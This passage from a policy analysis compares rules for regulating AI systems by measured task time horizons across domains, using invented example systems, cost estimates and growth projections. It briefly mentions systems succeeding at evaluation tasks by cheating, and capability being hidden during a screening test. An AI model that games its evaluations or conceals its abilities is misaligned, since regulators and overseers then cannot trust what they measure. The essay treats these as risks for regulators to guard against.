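Suppose the regulator uses 50 tasks, has three people attempt each one and pays them $150 an hour. With a limit of four hours, timing them would take 600 hours and cost $90,000. With a limit of 40 hours, it would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person, and cost $900,000. These figures exclude the cost of writing and checking the tasks. Laboratory work would also require equipment, materials and experts who may charge much more.

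Fifty tasks give only a rough estimate of the horizon. If a system completes half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. At a slope of 0.6, this means the true horizon could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate. To narrow that range to a factor of about 1.4 either way, the regulator would need 200 tasks, and timing people on them would cost $360,000 with a four-hour limit. These figures assume that every task is exactly four hours long and that the slope is known, so a real test would be less precise.

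For office and software work, these sums are small compared with the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. The same test could also be used on many developers' systems, although the regulator would have to replace tasks that leaked into training data. Finding qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them, and even AISI timed experts on only about a third of its cyber tasks.

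A regulator could save money by not testing every new version. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. A model met that standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months' worth of other improvements. A law could use a similar rule, but should also require an assessment when a developer gives a system new tools.

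### Tasks that cross domains

Real jobs often combine several kinds of work. Suppose the general agent has to order parts for a factory. It writes a program to work out what the factory needs, which would take a person two hours. It then collects prices from suppliers' websites, which would take 30 minutes, and enters the orders in an old desktop program, which would take ten minutes. Using the agent's horizons of 16 hours, 30 minutes and ten minutes, a slope of 0.6 in every domain and the assumption that the stages succeed or fail independently, the chances of success are:

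| Stage | Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 hours | 86% |
| Web browsing | 30 minutes | 50% |
| Visual computer use | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Whole job | 2 hours 40 minutes | 21% |

The 21% chance of success for the whole job is the product of the chances for its three stages. A software task of the same total length would have about an 83% chance, so the two short stages account for most of the difficulty.

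Now suppose the agent can write a script that enters the orders directly into the desktop program's database. If this counts as ten minutes of software work, the last stage succeeds 98% of the time and the whole job about 42% of the time. Even if the script took a person an hour to write, the agent would finish the whole job 39% of the time. If a human employee entered the orders by hand instead, the agent would complete the rest of the job 43% of the time.

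The agent is no better at operating a screen, so a new test of visual computer use would still give a horizon of ten minutes. A short horizon in one domain therefore limits a system only where neither the system nor its user can bypass that domain. Bypassing it may be impossible if a program can be used only through its screen, if a website blocks automated access, or if the work is physical. Even physical work may sometimes be bypassed. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

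The duties may also address the wrong risk. An agent above the software limit might have to submit its code for review, but a reviewer checking the script for errors might never ask whether the agent should be spending the factory's money. A requirement for human approval before any large purchase would apply no matter how the agent placed the order.

Treating the stages as independent is a simplification. If the agent always succeeded at the harder stages in the same attempts, because some jobs have clear instructions and others don't, its chance of finishing could be as high as 50%. The script would then make no difference, because browsing would still limit that chance to 50%. The result also depends on how one divides the work. If browsing were two independent 15-minute stages, the agent's chance of completing both would be 42% instead of 50%, and its chance of finishing the whole job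 would fall to 18%.

### Making mixed tasks a domain of their own

A supporter of domain thresholds could reply that mixed tasks can form their own domain, with their own tests and limit. The regulator would give the agent complete jobs and record how often it finished them, without having to assume that the stages were independent. *OSWORLD 2.0*, which combines imitation websites with desktop programs, is a partial example.

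But a mixed horizon depends heavily on the tools. If the three parts of the factory job kept the same proportions as its length changed, the general agent's 50% horizon would be about 51 minutes without the script and about an hour and 55 minutes with it. If code could also replace the browsing, perhaps because suppliers let programs request prices directly, the horizon would be about 11 and a half hours. A regulator who tested the agent without these tools would badly underestimate what a well-equipped customer could do with it, so the test should allow any tools that a customer could realistically supply.

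There are also too many mixtures of domains to test. Five domains can form 26 combinations of two or more, even before anyone decides how much of each kind of work to include. No regulator will time people on all of them, and a developer could argue that its product involves a different mixture from the one tested.

A better version of the reply would define mixed domains by what the law is meant to prevent. Breaking into a well-defended network and making a large unauthorized payment are both mixed tasks, and a regulator can test either from beginning to end without deciding how much of it is software. The resulting categories would resemble those of OpenAI and the EU, which are based on harms. Such categories fit poorly with kinds of work, which is useful here because a limit on completed attacks applies whether the system writes a script or clicks.

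Such domains would still need measurements of how long tasks take people. In cybersecurity, experts can attack self-contained targets safely and legally, as they do for AISI. Nobody can time people making a biological weapon, so the regulator would have to use harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the process and rely on experts to judge whether success at those parts would carry over to the whole.

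## How do these rules, and mixtures of them, classify the same systems?

Even with the same four-hour limit, one rule can cover an AI system that another exempts. The four systems below show where the rules lead to different classifications. The general agent is the same as before, and the theorem prover now has a 40-hour horizon in mathematics. The office assistant is good at using websites and desktop programs, while the coding tool can do little outside programming and mathematics. All the figures are invented, because no real system is known to have up-to-date horizon estimates in all five domains.

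| Domain | General agent | Theorem prover | Office assistant | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 16 hours | None | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Mathematics | 8 hours | 40 hours | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Scientific work | 1 hour | None | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Web browsing | 30 minutes | None | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Visual computer use | 10 minutes | None | 5 hours | 1 minute |

### The results with a four-hour limit

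The next table applies each rule to these systems. It adds a counting rule, which covers a system if its horizon exceeds four hours in at least two domains. The domain thresholds are four hours in every domain except mathematics, which has no limit.

| Rule | General agent | Theorem prover | Office assistant | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software number | Covered (16 hours) | Free (none) | Free (1 hour) | Covered (10 hours) |
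| Arithmetic mean | Covered (5.1 hours) | Covered (8 hours) | Free (2.6 hours) | Free (2.5 hours) |
| Geometric mean | Free (1.6 hours) | Undefined | Free (1.5 hours) | Free (27 minutes) |
| Median | Free (1 hour) | Free (none) | Free (1 hour) | Free (20 minutes) |
| Maximum rule | Covered (16 hours) | Covered (40 hours) | Covered (6 hours) | Covered (10 hours) |
| Two domains over the limit | Covered (two) | Free (one) | Covered (two) | Free (one) |
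| Domain thresholds | Duties for software | No duties | Duties for browsing and computer use | Duties for software |

The geometric mean and the median are the only rules whose results match on all four systems, and neither rule covers any of the systems. The assistant and the coding tool have almost the same arithmetic mean, although their strengths are nearly opposite.

The prover has no time horizon in four of the domains, so its geometric mean is undefined. Assigning a minimum value of one minute to each of those domains would give a mean of about five minutes. The minimum would have to exceed two and a quarter hours for the mean to reach four hours.

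The maximum rule, the counting rule and the median differ only in which of a system's horizons they compare with the limit. The maximum rule uses the longest, the counting rule the second-longest and the median the third-longest, which for the general agent are 16 hours, eight hours and one hour. Requiring three domains over the limit instead of two would therefore make the counting rule equivalent to the median, which exempts all four systems.

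### Which results are errors

A legislature that wants to permit specialist tools would consider it an error to cover the prover or the coding tool. The software number covers the coding tool, the arithmetic mean covers the prover, and the maximum rule covers both. The counting rule, the geometric mean and the median cover neither, but the geometric mean and the median also fail to cover the general agent.

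Suppose a legislature wants to catch every system with a dangerous ability, and it considers long horizons dangerous in every domain except mathematics. The maximum rule then misses no dangerous system. The rule based on the software number misses the assistant, the counting rule misses the coding tool, and the arithmetic mean misses both. Leaving out the prover would be an error only if someone showed that its proofs are dangerous.

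The two aims conflict over the coding tool. It is a specialist tool, but it can also complete ten-hour software tasks, and some of those could be cyberattacks. Any rule that gives the whole system one legal status fails one of the aims.

Domain thresholds would barely reduce the burden on the coding tool's developer compared with the maximum rule. The duties would apply only to software work, but that is nearly all the tool does. The general agent's developer would benefit more, because the agent could browse and operate a screen without triggering extra duties.

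### How far errors in measurement change the results

METR treats the human working time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in those times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is an informal forum analysis of software tasks, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so the factor is only a rough guide. Errors in other domains could well be larger, since fewer people have timed the tasks.

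Under the arithmetic mean, the law would no longer cover the agent and the prover if every horizon in the first table were divided by 2.3. If every horizon were multiplied by 2.3 instead, the law would also cover the other two systems, the assistant and the coding tool.

The counting rule's result would change for three systems. The agent's mathematics horizon would fall from 8 hours to 3.5, leaving it with one domain over the limit, and the assistant would have no domains over the limit. If the error were in the other direction, the coding tool's mathematics horizon would rise to 4.6 hours, giving it a second domain over the limit.

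The number under the maximum rule would change only for the assistant, whose longest horizon would fall to 2.6 hours, and the software number wouldn't change. That stability depends on the invented profiles, in which two software horizons are far above four hours and the assistant's is far below. A coding tool with a five-hour software horizon would be much harder to classify.

ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. A change of that size wouldn't alter any result in the table.

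### When software and computer use reach eight hours

A rule's results also change as developers release better systems. If a horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from h₀ to h₁ is:

T = D × log2(h₁/h₀)

In METR's 2025 comparison, the software horizon was about 100 minutes and the horizon for visual computer use was about 50 times shorter, or two minutes. Both were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, software would reach eight hours (480 minutes) after 4 × log2(4.8), or about nine months, and computer use after 4 × log2(240), or about 32 months. Counting from March 2025, the date METR gives for the 50-fold gap, software would reach eight hours in December 2025 and computer use in about November 2027.

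The first date was nearly right. Cotra recalls that the longest measured software horizon was still about five hours in mid-January 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee remarks that this doubled the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours. On these estimates, the horizon passed eight hours between nine and 11 months after March 2025. It isn't certain that it did, because the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours.

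The predicted crossing date depends on the calculation's starting date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 as 110 minutes, the longest before GPT-5. METR added Grok 4 to its measurements page in July 2025, so 100 minutes may describe the best systems of that summer better than those of March. Starting in July would move the predicted crossing to April 2026, about two months too late.

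The doubling time matters even more. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. At these rates, a horizon of 100 minutes in March 2025 would reach eight hours in January, May and July 2026 respectively. He had also seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought that date forward to August 2025. A legislature choosing a limit in early 2025 would therefore have faced plausible crossing dates almost a year apart.

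The choice of success rate would also have shifted the date. According to tdo, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These differ by about two and a half doublings, so a law that used the 80% horizon would have applied about ten months later.

The second date, November 2027, looks too early. The calculation predicts a computer-use horizon of about 27 minutes for June 2026, but the rough conversions of that month's benchmark scores gave 13 and 20 minutes. If 13 minutes is right, the horizon has been doubling every 5.6 months and would reach eight hours in late 2028. If 20 minutes is right, it has been doubling every 4.5 months and would reach eight hours in early 2028. Growth could also slow over the last four doublings, from 30 minutes to eight hours, if computer use follows the pattern that Fithian found in software.

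### What unequal growth does to the gap

If the software and computer-use horizons both double every four months, the software horizon stays 50 times as long, but the gap in hours grows. When the software horizon reaches eight hours, the computer-use horizon is just under ten minutes.

Growth rates differ between domains. In METR's comparison, the time horizon doubled about every three months on the mock AIME and about every 20 months for Tesla's driving software. The table keeps the doubling time for software tasks at four months and varies it for computer use.

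| Doubling time for computer use | Time to grow from two minutes to eight hours | Software horizon divided by computer-use horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 12.5 |
| 4 months | 32 months | 50 |
| 6 months | 47 months | 200 |
| 20 months | 13 years | About 1,400 |

Even if the time horizon for computer use doubled every three months, it would take more than five and a half years to catch up with the horizon for software. If its doubling time were instead two months longer than software's, the gap would quadruple within two years. METR doesn't know whether domains with short horizons will catch up or stagnate, because OSWorld was almost its only example of such a domain.

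For a general system, the choice of rule mainly affects when the law begins to apply. Suppose all of the general agent's horizons double every four months as new versions are released. The law would have first covered it eight months ago under the software number or the maximum rule, four months ago under the counting rule, and about six weeks ago under the arithmetic mean. It would first cover it in about five months under the geometric mean and in eight months under the median. The strictest and most lenient rules therefore differ by 16 months.

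A rule that looks only at a system's time horizon in software may never cover some specialist systems. For example, it will never cover a theorem prover that can't write software, even if the prover's time horizon in mathematics reaches a year.

### A cheap screen followed by domain tests

A law could combine a headline number with domain thresholds. The regulator would first measure each system's software horizon, then test the system in the other domains only if that horizon exceeded a low limit.

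This would save a lot of work. METR says an evaluation on its software suite involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Researchers have to fix broken tasks and check whether the system succeeded by cheating. Five suites of that size might take one team five to ten weeks per system. METR already skips some releases because it lacks capacity.

The screen has to be well below four hours. With a four-hour screen, the regulator would never test the assistant's browsing, because the assistant's software horizon is only one hour. With a 30-minute screen, the agent, the assistant and the coding tool would go on to the domain tests and get the duties shown in the table. The prover would be exempt after one test.

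A low screen also avoids one of the main problems with a software limit, which is finding tasks hard enough to test the best systems. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite, but a month later its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do almost all of it. A 30-minute screen wouldn't need eight-hour tasks.

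Setting the screen even lower would be risky. An error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered could make the assistant's one-hour horizon look like 26 minutes, so a regulator might prefer a 20-minute screen. But 20 minutes falls in the range where software tasks hardly differ in difficulty, so a trivial difference in ability could decide whether a system passes.

Some of the systems sent on for further tests would turn out to be poor at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A high benchmark score would therefore be misleading as a final test, but when it is used as a screen, the only harm is some unnecessary testing.

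A more serious problem is that a screen exempts the wrong systems. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1 already had a software horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so a 30-minute screen would send nearly every leading general model since then on to further testing. It would mostly exempt older models, smaller models and specialists. The biology system has a 40-hour horizon in scientific work but only a ten-minute horizon in software, so it would never be given the test that could reveal its ability.

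To prevent this, the law could send any system trained mainly for a listed field directly to the test for that field. The regulator would depend on developers to describe their training honestly. A developer could still hide a general model's programming skill during the screen.

The second stage inherits the weaknesses of domain thresholds, including the wide variation within a domain that OpenAI found in its own research work.

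### Counting the domains over the limit

The counting rule frees the theorem prover without requiring anyone to define a specialist. It also reduces false triggers. Suppose again that a system's true horizon is two hours in all five domains and that each measurement has an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding four hours. The chance that at least one does is 12%, but the chance that two or more do is:

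1 − 0.975^5 − 5 × 0.025 × 0.975^4 ≈ 0.6%

With the wider margin of error, a factor of four, the chance of a false trigger is 19% under the counting rule and 59% under the maximum rule. Correlated errors would reduce the counting rule's advantage, because they could push several horizons over the limit together.

The drawback of the counting rule is that one extremely dangerous skill is never enough to bring a system under it. The rule exempts the coding tool but also the biology system, however long that system's time horizon in scientific work becomes.

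The result also depends heavily on how the regulator defines the domains. If it split software into writing new programs and repairing old ones, and the coding tool had a ten-hour horizon in both, the tool would have two domains over the limit. If it merged browsing with visual computer use, which overlap a good deal, the assistant would have only one, and the rule would not cover it. The rule might not cover the general agent either, because its two long horizons are in software and mathematics. METR found similar horizons in those fields, and a regulator could reasonably treat them as a single domain of checkable reasoning.

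Every developer whose system is near the limit would therefore be affected by how the domains are listed. Under the maximum rule, merging two domains rarely changes a system's classification, because the longer horizon usually still exceeds the limit.

### The longest horizon with a test of generality

Another mixture keeps the maximum rule but exempts narrow systems. Suppose a system counts as general if its horizon is at least 30 minutes in two domains. The law then covers the agent, the assistant and the coding tool but exempts the prover. If the definition required three domains, the coding tool would also be exempt, because its third-longest horizon is 20 minutes.

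Under this rule, the treatment of the coding tool therefore depends on how the law defines generality. A legislature that wants to permit specialist tools can require three domains for a system to count as general, and one concerned about hacking can require two. The biology system is exempt under both definitions, so neither covers every dangerous ability.

A fixed definition also becomes stricter as AI improves. If the coding tool's horizons all doubled every four months, its third-longest would pass 30 minutes in a little over two months, and the tool would lose its exemption even under the three-domain definition. A successor to the biology system would lose its exemption in about six months, although 30-minute horizons outside science would hardly make it a general worker. Mainly systems like the prover would stay exempt, because their design prevents them from doing anything else.

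The regulator could regularly raise the 30-minute threshold to keep pace. But this would exempt some systems that the law previously covered, even though they were no less capable than before.

### Combining a list of dangerous domains with a count

A law could also cover a system if its time horizon exceeds four hours in one listed domain or in any two domains. If software and scientific work are listed, this rule covers the agent, the assistant, the coding tool and the biology system, but not the prover. That includes every system that a legislature concerned with dangerous abilities would want to cover.

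It still covers the coding tool, which is an error if the legislature wants to permit specialist tools. Removing a single entry, software, from the list would exempt the tool. The law would still cover the agent and the assistant, because each has two long horizons, and the biology system, because of its scientific work.

The legislature could list cybersecurity instead of software. The law would then cover a coding tool only if it could break into a defended network, however well it wrote accounting programs. AISI's tests show that this ability can be measured. The regulator would again have to test systems with any tools a customer could add, because a good programming system may need little more than those tools to become a good attacker.
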